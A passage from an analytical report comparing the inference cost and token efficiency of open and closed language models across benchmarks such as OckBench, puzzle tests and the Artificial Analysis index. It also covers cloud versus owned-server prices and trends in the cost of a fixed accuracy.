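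Recent designs therefore move the threshold in opposite directions. Reading only a small part of the cache makes long reasoning by small models more competitive, while a cache that doesn't grow with the model makes larger models more attractive to large providers. Repeating the *Kinetics* experiment with the eight Qwen3.5 sizes would show which effect is stronger in practice.

### Cloud prices and owned hardware

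Measured GPU time includes delays that FLOPs and memory traffic don't account for. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, LV and colleagues, 2025) tested R1-Distill models on up to four GPUs. The 14B model ran only 1.7 times as fast on four GPUs as on one, so each token used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. The 1.5B model was slower on several GPUs than on one, probably because the GPUs kept waiting for each other.

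Wani and colleagues measured the cost of running six open models on a server with eight B300 GPUs. They put the server's cost at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, and divided it by the number of tokens the server could generate. The last column shows the share of that capacity an owner would have to use for the server to be cheaper than the cloud.

| Model | Cloud price per million tokens | Own server, fully used | Cloud relative to own server | Use needed to break even |
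|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 25.6 times | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 20.0 times | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 13.6 times | 7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 4.5 times | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 2.8 times | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 2.0 times | 50% |

The gap between cloud and server costs depends more on prices than on the models. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-32B cost almost the same to run on the server, but the cloud price of Qwen3.6-27B, the newer model, was seven times as high. Wani and colleagues expect such gaps to shrink for dense models as prices settle. When reasoning was switched on, it accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of a run's cost.

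The server costs only partly match the simple rule. The 397B model cost less per token than the dense 27B model, as its smaller number of active parameters would suggest. But the rule overstates how much Gemma 4 26B-A4B saves over Gemma 4 31B. The 31B model uses almost eight times as many parameters per token but cost only 2.9 times as much.

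## Small and mid-size open models against larger reasoning models

Prices per token vary much more between model families than within them. In May 2026, a million generated tokens cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and about $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But open-weight models tend to generate more tokens than the leading closed models, and on some tests the extra tokens cancel the entire price advantage.

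### Price per token and price per question

Du and colleagues ran 37 models and settings on the 200 OckBench questions. They estimated the cost of each run's generated tokens from prices on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. The price per million tokens in the table is that cost divided by the number of generated tokens, in millions.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Price per million tokens | Cost of the run | OckScore |
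|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 | $30 | $79.6 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $30 | $28.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $25 | $37.4 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $0.28 | $4.7 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $15 | $9.5 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max | 80.0% | 72,626 | $0.87 | $12.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 3,263 | $12 | $7.8 | 73.2 |
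| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.0% | 55,329 | $3.20 | $35.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5% | 3,776 | $0.40 | $0.3 | 38.3 |

V4 Pro cost about a seventeenth as much per token as GPT-5.4, but it wrote 23 times as many tokens, so its run cost a third more. It was also slightly less accurate. V4 Flash cost less than a fiftieth as much per token as GPT-5.4 and wrote 26 times as many tokens, so its run cost half as much. It answered 165 questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 164.

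Long answers also take time. At 100 tokens per second, an average answer would take 14 minutes from V4 Flash and about half a minute from GPT-5.4.

The two mid-size open models in the table differ widely in cost. Qwen3.6-27B cost more than GPT-5.5 at medium effort and answered 52 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5.5. Most of that cost is due to the host's pricing. Wani and colleagues estimated that the same model costs 18 cents per million tokens on a fully used server, and at that rate the run would have cost about 2 dollars. Gemma 4 31B gave the cheapest correct answers, at 0.4 cents each, compared with 2.8 cents for V4 Flash and 5.8 cents for GPT-5.4. Someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running tests on code, could try Gemma first and send only the failures to a stronger model. This would avoid paying for the stronger model on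 83 of the 200 questions, though these are probably the easier ones.

OckBench also has a few results for large models that answer directly. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 26.0 percent with 260 tokens per question, and its run cost $1.6. Qwen3.5-9B, despite its very long answers, was less accurate and cost $3.5. Gemma was both cheaper and more accurate than either. (The leaderboard does not give Gemma's reasoning setting, and its short answers suggest that it reasoned little or not at all.)

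The closed model that generates the fewest tokens is not always the cheapest either. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, from late 2025, compared three models on a set of tests by Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.5 generated 48 million tokens, GPT-5.1 81 million and Gemini 3 Pro 92 million. Yet Opus cost the most to test, at $1,498, while GPT-5.1 cost $859 and Gemini $1,201.

Token gaps are probably wider on OckBench than on everyday questions, partly because of how Du and colleagues selected the questions. Their greedy decoding may also have caused open models to repeat themselves in loops, which a closed service that sets its own sampling would avoid.

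GPT-5.4's token count may also be too low. On mathematics, its average fell from 4,646 tokens at low effort to 3,235 at medium and 659 at high, although more effort should make answers longer. Du and colleagues exclude failed runs from their token averages, and about 18 failures among the 100 mathematics runs would make the high-effort figures consistent. If long answers failed most often, perhaps because they timed out, the average covers mainly short ones. The figures for GPT-5.5 at medium effort don't have this discrepancy, and V4 Flash generated 18 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 did at that setting.

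### How OckScore weighs tokens

Du and colleagues rank the models by their OckScore, which is accuracy minus $\lambda \ln(T/C+1)$, where $T$ is the average number of tokens, $\lambda = 10$ and $C = 10{,}000$. This penalty for tokens is 3.8 points for GPT-5.5 at medium effort and 8.4 points at xhigh. Medium effort therefore ranks first, 0.6 points ahead of xhigh, although it is 4 points less accurate.

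Both constants affect this result. If $\lambda$ were below 8.7, xhigh effort would rank above medium. $C$ determines how long an answer can be before its length lowers the score much. With $C = 10{,}000$, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens lowers the score by only 1.5 points, but going from 20,000 to 40,000 lowers it by 5.1. The penalty is therefore small for models that write a few thousand tokens, which include most of the closed models at the top of the ranking. With $C = 1{,}000$, medium effort would lead xhigh by 5.2 points, and even low effort, at 75 percent accuracy, would rank above xhigh.

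Du and colleagues calibrated OckScore's constants partly against 22 expectations about the ranking, such as that newer or larger models in a family should score higher. The chosen values satisfy 19 of them. A high OckScore for a large model is weak evidence that large models are more efficient, because the calibration favours that result. Du and colleagues do not present $\lambda = 10$ as economically optimal, and they got a $\lambda$ of about 20 when they fitted a curve to the models on the accuracy–token frontier.

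OckScore does not include prices. V4 Flash scores 19 points below GPT-5.4, although it was equally accurate and cost half as much. The ranking makes more sense for users who care more about waiting time than cost.

### Has the token gap closed since 2025?

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025) is an early comparison of open and closed models. Closed services usually hide the full reasoning, so the study counted the tokens each service charged for. For each question, it divided each model's token count by the count for the most token-efficient closed models, then averaged these ratios so that a few long answers would not dominate.

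In a study by Nous Research, open models typically used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. The study had only five trivial factual questions (such as the capital of Australia), six mathematics problems and eight logic puzzles, most of which were variants of two famous puzzles. Nous Research also left out problems on which some models would have needed more than 30,000 tokens, where the gap might have been larger.

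In one of the mathematics problems, the numbers of apples on six trees form an arithmetic sequence, the largest number is twice the smallest, and the total is 990. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average to find the largest number, 220, and gpt-oss-120b used 268. The smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result once, while R1 continued for dozens of lines after reaching the answer. Both models have open weights, so this 12-fold difference is better evidence of how OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their models than of how open and closed models differ in general.

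In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models in September and October 2026 on five sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro and two medical tests. The table gives the models' average accuracy and cost, using prices from the hosting company Together AI. The last column gives the average number of tokens, estimated from the cost by assuming prompts of about 260 tokens.

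| Model | Price per million generated tokens | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Estimated tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.96 | 79.0% | $8.86 | 2,200 |
| MiniMax M3 | $1.20 | 75.8% | $6.06 | 5,000 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | $1.28 | 79.1% | $5.46 | 4,200 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | $0.47 | 77.6% | $3.83 | 8,100 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.50 | 78.8% | $3.22 | 6,400 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | $0.60 | 70.0% | $2.79 | 4,600 |
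| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 | 78.2% | $0.84 | 2,900 |

Qwen3.8 Flash is cheaper per token than GLM-5.3 Flash, which is cheaper than gpt-oss-120b, but the order reverses for cost per question. V4 Flash is the best value for most purposes, because the three more accurate models lead it by less than one point and cost about 4 to 11 times as much.

Wang and colleagues also tested a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on four of the five sets. At high effort, Luna averaged about 1,080 tokens and 76 percent accuracy, while V4 Pro and V4 Flash scored 76 to 77 percent on the same four sets. The open models in the table used roughly 2 to 8 times as many tokens as Luna. The comparison is loose because the table includes MMLU-Pro and Luna's average does not, but it shows no sign that the gap has closed since 2025.

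DeepSeek has nevertheless improved relative to other open models. Its R1 generated far more tokens than gpt-oss-120b in 2025, whereas both V4 models now generate fewer than gpt-oss-120b at high effort and are 8 to 9 points more accurate. V4's median answer is much shorter than its mean. On GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro's median was 852 reasoning tokens, so a minority of very long answers accounts for much of its total.

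Luna was also cheaper than every open model in the table. At medium effort it cost about $0.37 per 1,000 questions, less than half as much as V4 Flash. Open weights therefore don't reliably mean a lower price per answer, even when the closed model is about as accurate.

Wang and colleagues tried to cut the open models' costs by stopping their reasoning early. After 1,500 reasoning tokens, they gave the question and roughly the last 1,000 tokens to Jev, a model that chooses among listed options without writing any text. This cut the cost to about a third of a full run's, while average accuracy fell from 76.9 to 75.8 percent. When the reasoning models answered from their own unfinished reasoning, they scored 71.7 percent. Jev scored 68.0 percent from the questions alone, so part of its success came from its own knowledge. Luna at low effort was cheaper than the combined system in all 28 comparisons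 and at least as accurate in 18 of them.

### When the puzzles get harder

Benchmark averages can hide how the gap between models changes with difficulty. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, such as Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees. A program generated puzzles at four levels of difficulty and checked the solutions. Each model attempted five puzzles of each kind at each level, or 105 per level.

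| Model | Trivial | Easy for humans | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 tokens | 69.5%, 10,180 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5%, 10,257 tokens | 44.8%, 19,033 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0.0%, 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 tokens | 53.3%, 20,633 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0.0%, 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,602 tokens | 56.2%, 29,714 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |

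(The paper's text gives some different figures for DeepSeek V3.2, including 51.4 percent on normal puzzles.)

Every model generated more tokens and solved fewer puzzles as difficulty increased. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level and generated the fewest tokens. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, generated the most at every level, with nearly six times as many on hard puzzles as on trivial ones. Qwen3-235B's answers were hardly longer on hard puzzles than on normal ones, although its accuracy fell from 21 percent to zero.

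The models differ more in tokens per solved puzzle than in tokens per attempt. On normal puzzles, GPT-5 generated about 30,000 tokens per solved puzzle, DeepSeek V3.2 60,000, Kimi K2 107,000 and Qwen3-235B 110,000. Qwen3-235B generated a third more tokens than GPT-5 per attempt, but 3.7 times as many per solved puzzle, because most of its attempts failed.

Berdoz and colleagues also examined what the open models used their tokens for. They used language models to split the open models' reasoning on Tents into claims and link each claim to the ones it followed from. In solved puzzles, longer reasoning contained more checking relative to the steps that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). The method is approximate, since a manual review found about three quarters of the sampled links fully correct. But the result suggests that the more verbose models could save tokens by checking less, at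 least on puzzles they can already solve.

Four models released in 2025 are not enough evidence for the paper's broad conclusion that hard puzzles expose fundamental limits to reasoning that more computation alone does not overcome. GPT-5 did much better than the others while writing less, so training can move the point at which accuracy collapses. Models have also improved quickly since then. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's best model above its cheaper Flash class rose from 30 points on the firm's Intelligence Index (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 53 (Gemini 4 Argon) in seven months. Repeating the puzzle test with current models would show whether they can now solve the hardest level.

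### What size explains and what training explains

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models, so nobody outside these companies can directly test whether closed models write less because they are larger. Du and colleagues assume that closed models in the same price tier, such as Claude Opus and Gemini Pro, are the same size. For MoE models they use the geometric mean of total and active parameters, which is about 280B for V4 Pro and 61B for V4 Flash. Their finding that larger models generally give shorter answers has some support within the Qwen3.5 family, but for closed models it depends on the assumed sizes.

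The DeepSeek V4 models, whose sizes are known, wrote answers of similar length on OckBench. In Wang and colleagues' tests, by the estimates above, V4 Pro wrote about 25 percent less than the much smaller V4 Flash. Differences in training can affect length far more, and can lead a smaller model to write less than a larger one. On the apple problem, gpt-oss-120b wrote less than a tenth as much as DeepSeek-R1, although it has less than a fifth as many parameters.

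Anthropic changed the length of its models' answers by a similar amount from one version to the next. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens and Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481, about a quarter as many. Accuracy fell from 84.5 to 83.0 percent. The price per token was the same, so the cost of the run fell from $142.9 to $37.4.

The totals are similar, but the results differ by subject. Opus 4.7 answered 6 more of the 40 science questions correctly, but 7 fewer of the 100 mathematics questions and 2 fewer of the 60 programming questions. Shorter reasoning may therefore have reduced accuracy in mathematics, although a difference of 7 questions could also be due to chance.

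Anthropic may also have changed the model's size between the two versions, but changes in training or in the default amount of reasoning are the more likely cause. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Opus 4.6 wrote about 58 million tokens on that index, twice as many as Opus 4.5. The next release used far fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on another test, so token use has not followed the steady decline expected from a trend toward larger and more concise models.

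Changing a single model's effort setting can produce differences this large. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at its five effort settings and found that token use ranged from 13.1 million at low effort to 143.7 million at max. The score rose from 58 to 66, about 2.3 points for each doubling of tokens. This 11-fold range in token use is wider than most of the gaps between open and closed models, so a comparison between them can depend heavily on the effort settings.

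### Long tasks and the newest models

OckBench and the multiple-choice tests have short prompts, so nearly all the cost comes from generated tokens. The Intelligence Index also includes agent tasks, in which rereading earlier steps adds to the cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides the total cost of a run, including the cost of the text the model reads, by the number of tasks.

In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the index. Artificial Analysis found that Argon used 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Astra cost $3.26 per task. Argon cost $1.99 with a launch discount and would cost $3.98 without it, more than Astra. So two closed models with the same score can differ as much in token use as open and closed models typically did in Nous Research's study.

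GPT-6 Astra's list price is $50 per million generated tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the 27,000 tokens it generates per task would cost $1.35, or about 40 percent of the total cost of a task. Input tokens must account for most of the rest. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million generated tokens over the whole index, or about 31 input tokens for each generated token.

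When reading accounts for most of the cost, a model that writes too much loses less of its price advantage. This could explain why DeepSeek's models compare much better on these tasks than on OckBench. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that on a set of strategy and operations tasks, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than V4 Pro but cost more than 100 times as much per task ($3.48 against $0.03). On a chart that Willison described, the July version of V4 Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at about $0.028 per task. Other open models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and the models that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3.

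These ratios can change quickly. In May, OpenRouter charged $0.87 per million generated tokens for V4 Pro, while in October Together AI charged $3.96 for a later version. At the October price, the tokens V4 Pro generated on OckBench would have cost $57.5 instead of $12.6.

Closed models still lead on accuracy. On the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53 points. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42, the largest Qwen3.8 model 40 and V4 Pro 36. Among open models, only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored higher than these. Small open models are much further behind. Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines, for example, scored 20 in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

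That same month, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 61 points. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon cost $6.44 per task, compared with $7.76 for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Neon generated about 15 percent more tokens than Carbon, but Google had cut the price per token by 25 percent.

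The differences in cost were larger when the models worked as coding agents. Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 58, at $12.61 and $15.47. Fable 5.2 cost 2.3 times as much per task as Neon. Its list price is 2.7 times as high, at $40 per million generated tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with $15 for Neon.

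## How the cost of a given accuracy has changed over time

Small, cheap models can now often reach scores that only the largest models could reach two years ago. Analysts measure how quickly this happens by fixing a score and tracking one of three quantities: the parameter count of the smallest model that reaches it, the price of running a model that reaches it, or the compute needed to train one. All three have fallen quickly, but lowering one can raise another. Training a small model on more data lets it match a larger one but takes extra training compute. Having it reason longer raises its score without adding parameters, but each answer costs more.

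### Accuracy per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 4B model that scores as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

The calculation needs a curve that links the reference model's size to its score. Small models trained on a modest budget mostly guess on benchmarks, so the team built the curve in two steps. They trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and measured their loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to a correct worked answer. To these results they fitted

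$$\mathcal{L} = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. They then used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. Running both curves backwards turns any score into an effective parameter count, for a reference model trained on one trillion tokens.

Among 29 open base models released since February 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for the later journal version of this analysis, which covers 51 models up to April 2025. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year.

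The effective sizes involve a lot of extrapolation. Gemma 2 9B has a density of about 3, so its effective size is about 27B, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The formula's loss also cannot fall below $bD^{-\beta}$, however large $N$ becomes, because $D$ is fixed at a trillion tokens. As a model's score approaches the level corresponding to this limit, its effective size grows without bound, and small differences in score produce large differences in density.

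Part of the trend comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which takes about 11 times the compute for a model of the same size. The law covers only base models with simple prompting. For reasoning models, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing parameter count with the FLOPs used to answer.

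Factual knowledge does not follow the densing law. Li found almost no improvement over time in factual scores at a fixed model size. Li calls this a falsification of the law, which is too strong because the regression measures the average of 100 models on obscure facts, while the law describes the best model on general benchmarks. The two results can both be true, and Li accepts that density has risen on reasoning tests.

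How much the Qwen models have improved depends on the test. Interpolation between the dense Qwen3.5 models suggests that one with about 8B parameters would match the older Qwen3-235B-A22B on GPQA, but that matching it on the broader SuperGPQA would take about 24B. The measured gain in accuracy per parameter is therefore three times as large on GPQA, whatever dense size is assigned to the older model.

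### Frontier scores on a consumer graphics card

In practice, a model often has to be small enough to fit on one graphics card. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming card to match the best model of any size. With weights stored in 4 bits, it put the limit at 28B parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40B for the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. For each of four measures, it drew one trend line through the best models that fit on a card and another through the best models of any size, then calculated the average time gap between the lines.

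The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, although the models that fit on a graphics card were also improving faster there, by 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

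Some of the catching up came from using a larger graphics card than the RTX 4090. By August 2025, the best model on GPQA Diamond within the larger card's size limit was LG's 32B EXAONE 4.0, which scored 74 percent. The best within the RTX 4090's limit was Microsoft's 15B Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, which scored 68.9 percent.

The size limit is too strict in another respect, because long reasoning takes up much less of the card's memory than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI sets aside 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of 8,000 tokens and notes that a 20,000-token answer would need about 15 GiB, leaving room for only about 25B parameters. But at the 8-bit precision it assumes, Qwen3-32B needs only about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5's hybrid attention was designed to store even less.

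The data for this comparison end in August 2025, and Epoch AI's newer figures cover open-weight models of any size. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have been about four months behind closed models on Epoch AI's capabilities index since January 2026, with an average gap about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading open model in that area was GLM-5.3, whose predecessor has 744B parameters and is too large to fit on any gaming card.

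GPQA scores give a rough check on how far models that fit on a single graphics card lag behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85 percent in August 2025, and Qwen reports 85.5 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, which came out in the first half of 2026, so the lag on this test was still under a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that restrictions on a frontier capability may hold for less than a year before anyone can run a model with that capability at home.

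### The price of reaching a score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying token counts from Epoch AI's test runs by the lowest price any host charged for the model. The prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, dated April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of mock AIME problems, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench.

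On each benchmark they fitted

$$\log P_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} + \beta_2\,t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $P_{it}$ is the price of running model $i$ at time $t$, $s_i$ is its score as a fraction, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. The term with $s_i$, called the logit, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so that going from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as going from 73 to 88. The coefficient $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

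The table shows how many times cheaper a fixed score became each year, with 90 percent intervals.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

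Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as the cost of a given accuracy falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The SWE-bench estimate is weak evidence for this because its interval includes a price increase. Across all open-weight models on GPQA, the cost fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, so the typical new open-weight model was not clearly better value than earlier ones.

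The filter itself biases the trend downward. Even if developers made no progress and released models at random prices, the best offer to date would occasionally improve, and the filter would keep mainly those improvements. The filtered rate is still the relevant one for a buyer who always switches to the best offer.

To isolate technical progress, the team used open-weight models, which sell closer to cost because any host can run them. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware and got about 3 times a year. Their hardware source reports that performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.3, but they treat this as a 30 percent fall in cost, which is a slightly larger factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5. Both results include gains from better training data, distillation and MoE designs as well as from algorithms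 in the narrow sense.

The price of reaching a given GPQA score fell fastest for high scores, dropping 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. Models with low scores were already cheap. The first model to reach a high score is expensive, often because it is large or reasons at length, and competitors then find cheaper ways to reach the same score.

The same data also support a faster decline in price. In another regression, Gundlach and colleagues predict the score from the date and the price. For the best-value models on GPQA, a year of progress at a fixed price adds 0.68 to the logit of the score, while a tenfold higher price adds 0.57. (The published coefficients agree with the table only if the price is in base-10 logarithms.) A year of progress is therefore equivalent to a price cut of about 16-fold ($10^{0.68/0.57}$), instead of 5.3-fold. On the AIME problems,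 it is equivalent to 29-fold instead of 11.7-fold. Models scatter around the trend, and each regression treats all of that scatter as error in the quantity it predicts, so the true rate probably lies between the two results. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, which is within this range for GPQA.

### Cheaper tokens and longer answers

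Prices per token have fallen faster than the cost of running a benchmark. Xiao and colleagues report that a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in December 2022, while a better model cost $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop in 20 months. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at equal performance. They say their own rates are lower because token use has grown and because their data cover a later period and many more models per benchmark.

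If the price per token falls tenfold while answers become five times as long, answering a question costs half as much as before. For the leading models, larger size and longer reasoning have more than offset the savings from falling token prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running these models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

A good part of the progress on GPQA came from higher spending. Among the best-value models, the logit of accuracy rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at a fixed price. Starting from 50 percent, accuracy would reach 79 percent after a year at the first rate and 66 percent at the second. Holding the price fixed made much less difference on AIME, where the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2. The team suggests that reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly raising the cost of running it, contributed more to the progress on AIME.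 For the seven models that set new GPQA records, the regression showed no effect of price, but price and date are hard to separate with so few models.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that average output length was growing fivefold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold for other models. The fivefold rate does not seem to have lasted. GPT-5.1 generated 81 million tokens on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index in late 2025. Fivefold annual growth would have raised that to about 310 million ten months later, but GPT-6 Astra generated 54 million in September 2026, and even Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort generated 144 million. The comparison is loose because the index had changed and effort settings differ, but fivefold growth should still be visible if it had continued. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.7 generated far fewer tokens than its predecessor, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated far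 more than its own predecessor on programming questions.

The growth estimate measures how many tokens new models write, regardless of their accuracy. At a fixed accuracy, token use has fallen in at least one well-measured case. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Epoch AI found that o4-mini at high effort used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only 5 million for that score in December. The newer model would be cheaper to run at this score if its price per token were less than 8.6 times that of o4-mini.

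Both trends can hold at once because a developer can use a better model to reach the old score with fewer tokens, or use more tokens to reach a higher one. Providers also do more work with the same chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

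### Training compute for a fixed capability

The training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, but estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten. For years the standard estimate was a threefold drop each year, from a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, so it leaves out gains from subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

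Epoch AI now gives a figure of about 6. The estimate relies on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and models a system's capability as

$$C = k \log F + b,$$

where $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is the gain from extra compute, and $b$ stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. The rise in $b$ over time, divided by $k$, gives the compute that better methods save. The result is very sensitive to $k$. Suppose that better methods add 10 points a year. If ten times the compute adds 13 points, the yearly saving is $10^{10/13}$, or about 6 times, but if it adds 8 points, the saving is about 18 times. The main analysis estimates $k$ from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

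A more direct calculation, for models from March 2023 to September 2025, gives much higher rates. For each threshold score on the Artificial Analysis index, it takes the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Averaged over the thresholds with weights, the training compute needed falls by a factor of 57 a year, often rounded to 60. The median is 16. The overall estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

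*A Rosetta Stone* includes a similar direct calculation, with a median rate of about a factor of 10 a year and a range from 2 to 400, but places it in an appendix as unreliable. The main reason for doubt is how widely the results vary. In the newer calculation, the rate is a factor of 2 a year at a threshold of 50 points and about 30,000 a year at 45. Including models with poorly known compute raises the rate at one threshold above $10^{16}$.

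Much of the spread comes from the models at the start and end of each line. xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, was the first model to reach 45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with a much smaller estimated compute budget, too soon for a tenfold improvement in algorithms to explain the difference. At the end of each line, the method picks the lowest compute estimate for that level, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also used a very large amount of compute, lowers the average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is more credible.

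A harder objection is that the calculation uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counts only training compute, mostly from pretraining. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But it generated so much more text that it cost more to run. A reasoning model can match an older model's score with less training compute partly because it uses more compute when it answers. This cannot fully explain the Qwen result, however, because the two models' base versions scored about the same without any reasoning training.

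The author and the critics disagree less about how much the training compute needed for a given score will fall than about what that fall would show. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. The author predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute. A critic who called the method unreliable predicted a thirteenth, but said such a fall would overstate the improvement in algorithms. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index (the top models scored 53 in September 2026), so the prediction can be tested only on the old version.

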